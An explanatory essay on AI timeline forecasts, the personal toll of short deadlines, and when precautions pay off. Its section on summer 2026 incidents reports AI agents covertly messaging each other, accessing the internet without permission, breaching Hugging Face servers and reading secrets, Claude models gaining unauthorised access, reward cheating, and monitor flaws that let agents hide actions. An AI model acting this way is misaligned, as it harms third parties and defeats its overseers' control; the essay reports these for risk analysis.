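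| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Newspapers reported the move to later dates in January 2026. Antena 3's headline translates as "The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon". tportal's Croatian version of the story, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, said in its headline that Kokotajlo had warned of the end of the world by 2027 and then changed his mind. Both articles explained further down that 2027 had only been the most likely year.

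The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which exaggerates the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the change looks like three and a half years when measured from 2027, the old most likely year. Some newspapers also mistook the default setting of the group's online model, which used Lifland's assumptions, for Kokotajlo's own view. The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

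This kind of confusion continued in April 2026, when Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* called 2027 the "prophesied AGI moment" and reported that the forecasters now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those dates match Kokotajlo's and Lifland's earlier medians for a different milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

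By November, Kokotajlo's median date was roughly back where it had been when the scenario came out, so it was premature to treat January's revision as proof that the scenario was wrong. But a reader could also reasonably conclude that a median that moves about two and a half years and back in 19 months is a poor guide to the exact year.

### How accurate the scenario has been

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the forecasters also checked their scenario against events. They estimated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. In the scenario, AI goes from automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027, starting in January, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, this process would start about 32 months after publication,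 in December 2027, and finish in mid-2029. Because the forecasters expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, they moved the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Some individual predictions were closer than others. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The overall figure depends on how the results are averaged. The preferred method gives 58–66%, but counting each prediction separately gives a median of 84%, partly because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

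The forecasters were grading their own predictions, which extended no more than nine months ahead, so this is an easier test than the events of 2027. In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised the estimate to 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR's findings about Anthropic were right, AI was already speeding up AI research as much as it does five months later in the scenario. On this evidence the scenario was somewhat too fast in 2025 but has not failed.

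Another forecast of AGI by 2027, in the essay *Situational Awareness*, has a similar record. *situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions, with three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which has little to do with when AGI arrives.

### What opponents made of 2025

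Opponents of regulation were already calling warnings about AI wrong before 2027. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people had expected to be a large step towards AGI. It set records on benchmarks, but technical faults and the sudden withdrawal of older models spoiled the launch, and many users were disappointed. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, an excerpt from an article for *MIT Technology Review*, quotes the responses of two White House advisers. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" ("doomer" is a common name for someone who fears an AI catastrophe). Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong".

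One disappointing product in August 2025 couldn't prove *AI 2027* wrong, because even its most likely year was more than a year away. Kokotajlo called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest", though he had pushed back his own median forecast that same month.

The 20 people interviewed for the article hadn't changed their minds about the danger. Most had moved their forecasts slightly later, and some were relieved to have more time. But they feared that Washington was overreacting to short-term disappointments and that recent laws such as California's SB 53 were now vulnerable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that their case "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued that AGI would deserve far more attention even if it only became possible at some point in the next 30 years.

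Russell's answer is right about the argument itself, but not about every presentation of it. In August 2025, according to *the ai doomers are getting doomier* (2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said "We're two years away from something we could lose control over". People who heard that will reasonably check in August 2027 whether he was right, although "could lose control" is vague enough that they may disagree.

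It is also unclear how much harm the supposed failure of short timelines did. Sacks and Krishnan worked for an administration that wanted lighter regulation, and they would probably have opposed the warnings anyway. Almost two years earlier, a week after President Biden's executive order on AI, TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* welcomed a backlash that no missed prediction could explain. A slow year probably did more to strengthen opponents' arguments than to create new opponents.

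Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that warnings of imminent AGI did harm because some people believed them. He says they made governments eager to have AI and led them to start using unreliable systems in war. He also says the warnings drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and sexual deepfakes, and may leave nobody listening when real AGI arrives. These effects could occur together, since a defence ministry might rush to acquire AI while voters grew tired of hearing about it. But governments had other reasons to want military AI, including rivalry with China, so it is hard to say how much the warnings contributed.

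### What changed in 2026

US policy became more cautious in 2026, at least about security. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the order set up a process for assessing new models and required a 30-day security review before the general release of the most powerful ones. *AI and Its Discontents* found no sign that officials thought AI inherently dangerous, but found that they had begun to recognise that it carried risks. Within a year of the GPT-5 launch, the same administration had adopted a precaution that people worried about AI had wanted for years.

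In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and by the autumn some leaders of AI companies were themselves calling for slower development. These events support the reader who told Ó hÉigeartaigh that visible progress would keep the issue alive. If warnings about AI had lost all credibility in 2025, company leaders would probably not have repeated them a year later. However, the attack on Hugging Face can't explain the executive order, which came before it. Governments may also respond to what AI does without trusting the people who forecast it.

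*AI 2027* predicted how much more the public would care about AI. In August 2026, AI Futures Project called this prediction its biggest error, because the survey it was using showed no increase. The group suspects that it chose a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. Still, the survey result is a reason to doubt that people automatically become more concerned as AI improves.

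None of these reactions shows how a missed date by itself affects trust. Sacks's post shows how an opponent argued, and the January headlines show what editors thought readers would click on. To measure the effect, researchers could tell a random half of a group that a well-known forecaster had postponed a predicted date, give everyone the same new warning, and compare how seriously the two halves took it. They would also need to test whether moving the date closer again restored trust, as Kokotajlo's changes during 2026 might have done.

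### Hedged and confident messages

Hastings-Woodhouse and Ó hÉigeartaigh both want people who warn about AI to emphasise how uncertain it is when transformative AI will arrive. Hastings-Woodhouse wants campaigners to explain that a law is meant to guard against a catastrophe that might not happen. She also suggests, less confidently, that they publish fewer forecasts and more plans for an early arrival, because a plan for 2027 would differ little from a plan for 2028.

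A reader of her article objected that hedged language doesn't produce urgent political action. The reader argued that overconfidence damages a speaker's reputation mainly among technical experts, and that the public and policymakers matter more. The reader put the chance that AGI leads to disaster at about 90%, and was willing to be mocked if it didn't. A confident warning also accurately reflects that belief, though it would be misleading from someone who put the chance at 10%.

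Others doubt that hedging helps, because many people hear any mention of a risk as a firm prediction. The reception of *AI 2027* partly supports them, since headline writers treated 2027 as a deadline despite the scenario's careful statements of uncertainty. But in the road-salting experiment, people made better decisions when they saw the probability of ice, so audiences can use a probability if it reaches them. *AI 2027* made that less likely by putting the date in its title and the probability on its website.

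Yudkowsky later wrote that when he saw the title "AI 2027", he thought it sacrificed credibility in 2027 for short-term gains. Kokotajlo replied that the team would probably have changed it if Yudkowsky had complained beforehand. In the team's survey to choose the name, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". In hindsight he thinks only the third would have been better. One participant in the discussion defended the title because the alternatives would have attracted less attention. Another thought the exact year hardly mattered, because calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have protected its credibility if AI still looks like an ordinary technology at the end of 2027, and nobody will hold the title against it if AI clearly doesn't.

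Much of this disagreement depends on how soon each person expects transformative AI. Let p be the chance that it arrives soon enough for today's warnings to be the ones that matter. Suppose that a confident message makes an adequate response more likely by an amount g if AI arrives early, but less likely by an amount l if it arrives late, because people have stopped listening. The confident message is better when

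p × g > (1 − p) × l.

g has to be more than four times l at Toby Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, but only larger than l at a 50% chance. People with short timelines therefore have more reason to speak confidently, in addition to being surer of their dates. The reader who objected to hedging also thinks l is close to zero among the public. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is substantial, and neither has measured it.

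Lifland and colleagues have since taken the same risk again. The full title of their November 2026 post includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text is more cautious, giving a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. If such AI has not arrived by the start of 2028, the title will be much easier to quote than the range.

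## What a short deadline does to the people who believe in it

Someone who believes that transformative AI is two or three years away has reason to work through weekends and to put off holidays, children and saving for old age. Most of these choices do little harm if the date is right, but if it is wrong, the person has to live with the consequences and may be less able to work on the problem when transformative AI does arrive.

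*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the danger by comparing a burning house with one that is sinking into quicksand over several decades. Fear helps people trapped in the burning house because it gets them moving. In the sinking house, the same fear leaves people just as trapped, and exhausted too. According to the post, people who worry about AI have been trying to frighten others into action for about twenty years.

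A deadline that keeps moving makes this worse. Someone can get through a year of 70-hour weeks by promising themselves a rest at the end. If the forecast then slips by two years, the reasons for not resting are as strong as before, but the person is more tired. If the hazard rate is constant, as in the earlier calculations from Toby Ord's forecast, the expected wait never gets shorter, so a person who plans to rest when the danger has passed may never rest.

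### Burnout and overload

The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines burnout as a syndrome caused by chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It has three dimensions: exhaustion, growing mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness. The WHO does not class burnout as a medical condition and applies the term only to work. Lying awake worrying about human extinction is therefore not burnout in this sense, although it could make burnout more likely.

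Most of the research on overload is about hospitals. *Occupational Risk Factors for Burnout Syndrome Among Healthcare Professionals* (2024) pooled dozens of studies and found that long hours multiplied the odds of burnout by 1.23, a heavy workload by 1.97 and high job demands by 3.14. If 30% of staff would otherwise be burnt out, long hours would raise the share to about 35%, a heavy workload to about 46% and high job demands to about 57%. The results varied widely between studies, so the averages are rough, but hours seem to matter less than how demanding the work is.

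It is harder to show that overload comes before exhaustion. *Work Demands, Burnout, and Withdrawal Behaviors Among Healthcare Workers* covers 18 studies of workload, but 15 of them measured workload and exhaustion at the same time, so their results may reflect exhausted people rating the same job as heavier. In the other three, staff who began with too much work became more exhausted over the next 12 to 18 months.

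*A systematic review including meta-analysis of work environment and burnout symptoms* (2017) looked only at studies that followed people for one to five years, in many kinds of job. It rated the evidence that heavy workloads lead to exhaustion as limited. It found stronger evidence that people become less exhausted when they have control over their work, and more exhausted when they get little support. If that applies to AI safety, an established researcher who chooses their own projects may cope with long hours much better than a newcomer on a three-month contract whose manager is too busy to answer questions.

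### Surveys and stories from AI safety

The best available figures come from a survey that Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, described in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on AI, other risks to humanity's survival, animal welfare and similar causes. Of those who answered, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% reported some experience of burnout, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said psychological difficulties at least moderately reduced their effectiveness. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

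The respondents chose to answer a survey about psychological difficulties, so the true rates of those difficulties are probably lower. The headline figures also combine people with short timelines and everyone else, including people who work on factory farming and have no AI deadline.

It is also unclear whether the rates are unusual. Hazell (2026), in *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, considers them high even after allowing for who chose to answer. A reader replied with comparisons that an AI model had found, including a survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers in which 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. The reader suspected that long hours, competition for status and insecure jobs explain much of the strain in both fields, and that people in AI safety may prefer the more flattering explanation that they suffer because their work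 is so important. Another reader objected that academia is notorious for poor mental health, so similar rates there are not reassuring.

Insecure jobs are common. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, followed up with 18 people five months after they finished an extended stay, and 17% were unemployed. MATS also reports that about 80% of its former participants still work in AI safety. That doesn't suggest a mass departure, but the 80% includes people who move from one temporary position to another.

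First-person accounts suggest how a belief about AI might add to ordinary pressure, though they can't show how often it does. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (2026) describes a summer at Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area. One participant arrived well connected in the field and fairly sure of making a major life change to work in it. They burned out quickly, moved back towards a more conventional career and gave up some of their existing AI safety work. Conversations about AI with colleagues over lunch and housemates in the evening seemed to contribute, along with the workload. A senior manager suggested that people there burn out even without working the longest hours because they find it hard to justify stepping away when so much is at stake.

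In *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, someone whose forecast had shortened by about 20 years in a few months compared it to a terminal diagnosis and sought counselling. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to the post about 2028, wrote that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have his timelines lengthen again, which had not happened between 2020 and 2024. His forecast moved earlier again in 2026, so that relief may not have lasted.

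### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposed that people who focus on AI catastrophe should stop and seriously reconsider in January 2028 if the situation still felt "basically like it does today" (mid-2025). The post called this a collective stop-loss order, after an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Deciding in advance matters because people in the middle of an emergency can always find a reason to carry on a little longer.

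The post also suggests that some people may be projecting old emotional pain onto the world, so that every year seems more desperate than the last regardless of what is happening in AI. Its author admits that this theory would be hard to disprove and might be wrong, but a reader who rejects it could still want a review date.

Readers objected mainly to the date. One said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032–2037 the most likely period, and that about 80% of recorded predictions would give no reason to expect anything dramatic by 2028. The post's author hadn't known this. Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power will probably slow around 2030 if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then. Someone else thought most people should do the opposite of what the post proposed, resting now and working harder as the end gets closer.

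The objection is still a good one for people with broad forecasts. Ord's figures give about a 95% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by January 2028, so these people will learn almost nothing if it hasn't. Eli Lifland and his colleagues would learn rather more, because they give roughly even odds of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before then.

The condition is also vague. AI agents have broken into a company's systems since mid-2025, and heads of AI companies have called for slower development, so the situation arguably no longer feels the same. But the post also suggests reconsidering if 2028 brings more signs of growing danger than actual disaster. People would see that pattern both in a false alarm and in the years before a real catastrophe. They could avoid this problem by choosing a review date from their own forecast and writing down what they expect to see by then, and they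 could still take holidays in the meantime.

### Leaving a degree

Joshua Clymer, a second-year student at Columbia University, took a gap year in 2022 to work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. He told Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) that he didn't expect to go back. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades, and he wanted to help prevent a catastrophe while he still could. He could easily have finished the two remaining years of his degree in that time, so the stronger part of his argument was that the safety work couldn't wait.

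Alice Blair had a much shorter deadline in mind. She enrolled at MIT in 2023, so a four-year degree would have finished in 2027. According to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*, she left because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate", and she now works at the same nonprofit as a technical writer.

Both of them had useful work to go to, which makes leaving less risky. A reply in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI* strongly discourages almost anyone who wants a high-impact career from dropping out without an excellent alternative. It adds that degrees may become more valuable to employers, since AI will make it harder to distinguish applicants by work tests. That prediction is a guess, and there doesn't seem to be any study of what happened to students who left because of AI. A gap year is a safer first step because it lets someone try the work before giving up their place.

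### Five years without saving

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 50%. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports an October 2026 interview in which he said he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade.

Suppose a 30-year-old who saves $10,000 at the end of each year stops for five years, spends the money, and then starts again and continues until 65. The loss depends on the return, which is an assumption here, stated after inflation:

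| Yearly return | Savings at 65 without the break | Lost by stopping for five years | Extra saving needed each year from 35 to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $605,000 | $129,000 (21%) | $2,700 |
| 5% | $903,000 | $239,000 (26%) | $3,600 |
| 7% | $1,382,000 | $438,000 (32%) | $4,600 |

At a 5% return, a person who skips the first seventh of the payments loses about a quarter of the final sum, because the earliest payments have the longest time to grow. If the deadline moves and they skip another five years, the total loss rises to about $426,000, or 47%. If an employer would have added 50 cents to every dollar, each loss is 50% larger in dollars.

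The example also shows how sure someone has to be before it makes sense to stop saving. At a 5% return, each dollar they don't save leaves them with an average of $4.78 less at 65. If they value a dollar in retirement as much as a dollar now, stopping makes sense only if they see more than a 79% chance that the savings will be worthless. At a 3% return, the threshold is 61%. Believing in short timelines isn't enough to meet either threshold, because transformative AI could arrive next year and people could still need money.

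*Rational retirement plans* argues that superintelligence will make savings almost worthless. If it is disastrous, nobody will be alive to spend them, and if it goes well, technology will make a small amount of money go so far that more will hardly matter. The Straits Times' *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* accepts that savings would be useless in a disaster, but argues that people should otherwise still save. If AI cures cancer, people will need money for a longer retirement, and if it disappoints investors, markets may take years to recover. There is also no guarantee that everyone would share in the new wealth.

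People who work on AI risk disagree about this too. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises interviews with six of them. Zvi Mowshowitz sees roughly a 70% chance of catastrophe in his lifetime but still plans for retirement, partly for peace of mind. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, saves more than he used to because AI might take away his ability to earn. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of extinction within a century at 99.9% unless humanity changes course, which is far above the threshold, but he saves as much as he can. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* reports that he told Business Insider he would prefer not to be poor if he survived. The threshold leaves out that concern because it treats a dollar as equally valuable to someone with savings and someone without.

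Saving outside a retirement account is less drastic than spending the money. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Marketplace that he wasn't paying into a retirement account because he wanted money he could reach in a disaster. Someone who invests the same amount outside a retirement account gives up tax advantages and any employer contribution but keeps most of the growth.

### Children and family life

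A person who stopped saving can catch up at a price, but someone who postpones having children may not be able to, and a five-year delay is much riskier at 37 than at 27. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg for 80,000 Hours, said that some of her colleagues have to decide whether to delay or give up having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. David Krueger, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Evitable, has chosen not to have children, according to Dagens PS. Others wonder whether it is right to have a child who might not grow up. Nobody seems to have counted how many people have made such decisions because of AI, or how many regret them.

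Smaller sacrifices can also be hard to make up for. One parent who answered the question about shorter timelines was spending two-thirds of the time working in San Francisco while the rest of the family lived in Boston, and would probably have settled in Boston if they had expected transformative AI to take 30 years. If it does take that long, the child will have grown up in the meantime.

### When the sacrifice is reasonable

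Urgency also helps people do good work. Greenberg thinks that believing you have found an important problem can give life meaning and connect you to others who share the belief. A reader of Hazell's post pointed out that the same high stakes cause both the stress and the willingness to change careers and work hard, so it may be difficult to remove the stress without losing the willingness. The date doesn't motivate everyone, though. Someone who replied to the 2028 proposal had worked about as hard as possible since 2015 and expected to do the same if transformative AI came five years sooner or 15 years later.

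Whether it makes sense to work at an unsustainable pace depends on how much time is left. Suppose a researcher does 50% more than a normal year's work for two years, then burns out and leaves the field. A colleague working at a normal pace catches up after three years and then pulls ahead. The sprint produces more only if transformative AI arrives within those three years. Ord's forecast gives an 87% chance that it will arrive later than that or not at all. Someone who sees a 50% chance of arrival within five years should still put that figure at about 66%, assuming a constant hazard rate. The sprint can still be the better choice if work matters much more when AI comes early, or if the person thinks AI is more likely than not to arrive within three years.

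The example overstates the benefit of sprinting, since few people get 50% more done by working 50% longer. Greenberg compares people who work this way to a runner who tries to win a race by sprinting the whole way. But a person who understands the odds may reasonably accept exhaustion, a smaller pension or an unfinished degree for the sake of work they think is vital. Organisations that encourage others to make that choice are harder to defend, because the people running a fellowship can count each new recruit as a success and may never find out that the recruit burned out six months later.

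## When being late really costs more than being early

The case for preparing early assumes that going without a precaution would do far more damage than taking it. Nobody can measure that damage for transformative AI. In the summer of 2026, however, two AI companies experienced on a small scale the consequences of strengthening safeguards after something had gone wrong.

### Lead time and notice

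A precaution's lead time is how long it takes to put in place. Notice is the time from the first sign that convinces someone with the power to act until the harm occurs. A precaution comes too late when its lead time is longer than the notice. Better forecasts can give more notice, and groundwork can shorten the lead time, so acting in time doesn't depend entirely on predicting dates.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to training runs in May. Agents that should have been working separately began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and one reached the internet without permission on 26 May. A team inside the company noticed some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before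 Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. By 11 July the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

The breach came 46 days after the first unauthorised internet access. After discovering it, OpenAI took about four weeks to require monitors for all training and testing in which its most capable models use tools. It might therefore have had enough time in the spring if the right people had understood the signs. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what the other team had seen. They had the affected system rebuilt and restarted the tests, and the agents soon found another way to communicate. Governments could lose warning time in the same way if the officials who watch AI can't quickly reach those who can act. The new rule might also normally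 take longer than four weeks to introduce, because OpenAI had halted much of its research and was treating the work as an emergency.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it used them on many training runs, but not on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That result probably makes the system look better than it is, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

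### What the delay cost

Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 passwords and other secrets inside OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models it offers to the public, and OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

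Much of the later cost came from stopping work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. Some of the cost and delay would have been necessary anyway, because OpenAI had separately found that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Only the extra cost of rushing the work came from being late.

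OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the models it monitors. About ten weeks passed between the agents' first message and the discovery of the breach. Starting early enough to monitor those ten weeks would have used roughly as much computing power as the models use in two weeks, or as much as a two-week pause would have left unused if the machines stood idle.

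But nobody knew in advance that the trouble would start in May. If OpenAI had begun monitoring a year earlier, it would have paid for another ten weeks' worth of computing power, about five times the cost of the pause. On these figures alone, starting a year early would have cost more than starting late. The case for early monitoring depends on what these figures leave out: the harm to Hugging Face, the longer hold on the largest training run, and the chance that a similar failure would have been much worse.

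Hugging Face also bore costs that OpenAI could have prevented. It asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and the agents' full records. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that OpenAI had agreed to neither. A company that doesn't have to pay for damage to others will underestimate the loss and prepare too late. Lawsuits can correct this, but slowly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the breach. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from practices the state considers risky. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes the attorney general's claim that the breach was one of 80 known incidents, and OpenAI's reply that the suit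 singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April, after its security team concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the drive's targets by early summer, which suggests a lead time of two or three months.

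This didn't prevent Anthropic's own incidents. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three cases, after someone mistakenly left internet access open in an outside company's test environment. Anthropic admits that its earlier work missed tests of this kind. It then paused outside cybersecurity tests and stopped some of the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the training pauses were meant to give Anthropic time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sandboxes (isolated environments) where models run code.

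Problems caught early sometimes took very little time to fix. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to cheat its reward system, went back to an earlier version and lost three days of work. In April, it found so many faulty training tasks that it stopped all changes to them for about a month. The problems differed in size, so the comparison isn't exact, but the first took only days to correct because the company saw the behaviour when it was new.

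OpenAI had to stop training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and by then or soon afterwards had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These incidents did serious harm, but people could recover from it. Engineers could rebuild the systems, investigators could read the agents' messages, and OpenAI could call the breach a "warning shot" and change its practices. If a model permanently escaped human control, there would be no such chance to recover. The incidents are therefore evidence that companies can be late even when they have working safeguards, but they are a poor guide to how much harm a catastrophe would do.

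### Precautions that only partly work

If a precaution prevents only a share e of the loss, the cost-loss rule becomes

p × e > C/L.

A precaution that costs 2% of a possible loss and would prevent all of it is worthwhile when the chance of the loss is above 2%. If it would prevent only half the loss, the chance has to be above 4%, and if it would prevent a fifth, above 10%. If it would prevent only 1%, it isn't worthwhile even when the loss is certain.

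Immature science lowers e. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and it called the field "unsettled science". The Straits Times reports that METR and the research group Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

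Using several imperfect safeguards together can help. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on one safeguard, the setup of the test environment. If each of three safeguards stops half of all failures, and they fail independently, only one failure in eight gets past all three. But this calculation is too optimistic if the same weakness defeats several safeguards at once. For example, an agent that gains control of a company's network may be able to reach both the company's sandboxes and the system meant to monitor them.

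When to act also depends on whether a precaution may become more effective. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a disaster within five years, with a constant hazard rate, and a precaution costs a tenth of the loss. If it would prevent 40% of the loss today, it isn't worth its cost, because it would save only 8% of the loss on average (0.2 × 0.4). If a year's research would raise its effectiveness to 80%, waiting would leave the first year unprotected, with about a 4.4% chance of disaster, but would still have an average net benefit of about 3% of the loss. Acting today would be better only if the present version prevented more than about 65% of the loss. This assumes that researchers can improve the precaution without experience of using it.

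A precaution could make disaster more likely, for example if a restriction let a less careful developer take the lead. When a precaution does this, e is negative, so no value of L can justify it, and a larger L makes it worse.

### People who die while others wait

When a precaution slows AI down, people lose whatever good the AI would have done in the meantime. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI a common subject of concern, thinks many people overlook this loss. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that humans controlled might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing.

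Bostrom deliberately takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it increases average life expectancy if

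(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance of failure. The answer is any x below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk under the same formula would be 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching, although most people who want more preparation would like to launch later and more safely.

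Bostrom's next model includes that option. Safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, while people continue to die from ordinary causes. These are the delays that his formula recommends:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None | None | 20 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
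| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when safety progress is moderately fast or when the initial risk is extremely high. Waiting is usually pointless if progress is very slow, and it soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast.

With each year of delay, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying before the benefits arrive. In Bostrom's model, waiting makes sense only while another year of safety work would reduce the risk of extinction by roughly two percentage points or more. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch under this model is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Many people would find that reckless. Bostrom recognises that few of us would accept a coin toss that would either kill us or double our remaining years, and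 adding this reluctance to the model lengthens the delays somewhat. Valuing distant years less usually lengthens them too, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

#### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who give great weight to people who might live in the distant future, object to leaving those people out. An AI disaster that killed everyone would also prevent every later generation from existing, while a ten-year delay would only postpone the good future. If that future would last a billion years, the delay would remove one part in 100 million of it. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) made a similar argument and concluded that very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

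Even longtermists wouldn't wait for ever, because nuclear war or another disaster could destroy civilisation first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder that balances this background risk against the risk of launching AI. If the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year, and safety work again removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to about 0.9%. Starting from a 50% risk, that takes about 38 years, compared with nine on the person-affecting view.

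Two people can agree about the technology and still differ by almost three decades on how long to delay it, because only one of them counts people who don't exist yet. More evidence about AI can't resolve that difference. Someone who gives weight to both views might prefer a delay somewhere in between, but there is no formula for how much weight each should get. Existing people also disagree among themselves. Someone who is old or seriously ill gains more from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old who can wait, but may also want a later one for the sake of their grandchildren.

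#### When a pause does the most good

In his more detailed models, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from the time after. Before then, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will still apply. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and perhaps use it in their research. He expects safety to improve very quickly for the first weeks or months and more slowly after that. In these models, the best plan is often to move quickly towards AGI and then pause for a few months to a few years before using it widely. He thinks the decision about wider use should depend on test results, and he warns that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

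This is a strong argument against stopping AI development too early but a weaker one against preparing early, because a pause agreed by several governments needs a treaty and trained inspectors, and work on those has to begin years ahead. Bostrom considers it more attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, which needs no treaty, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months.

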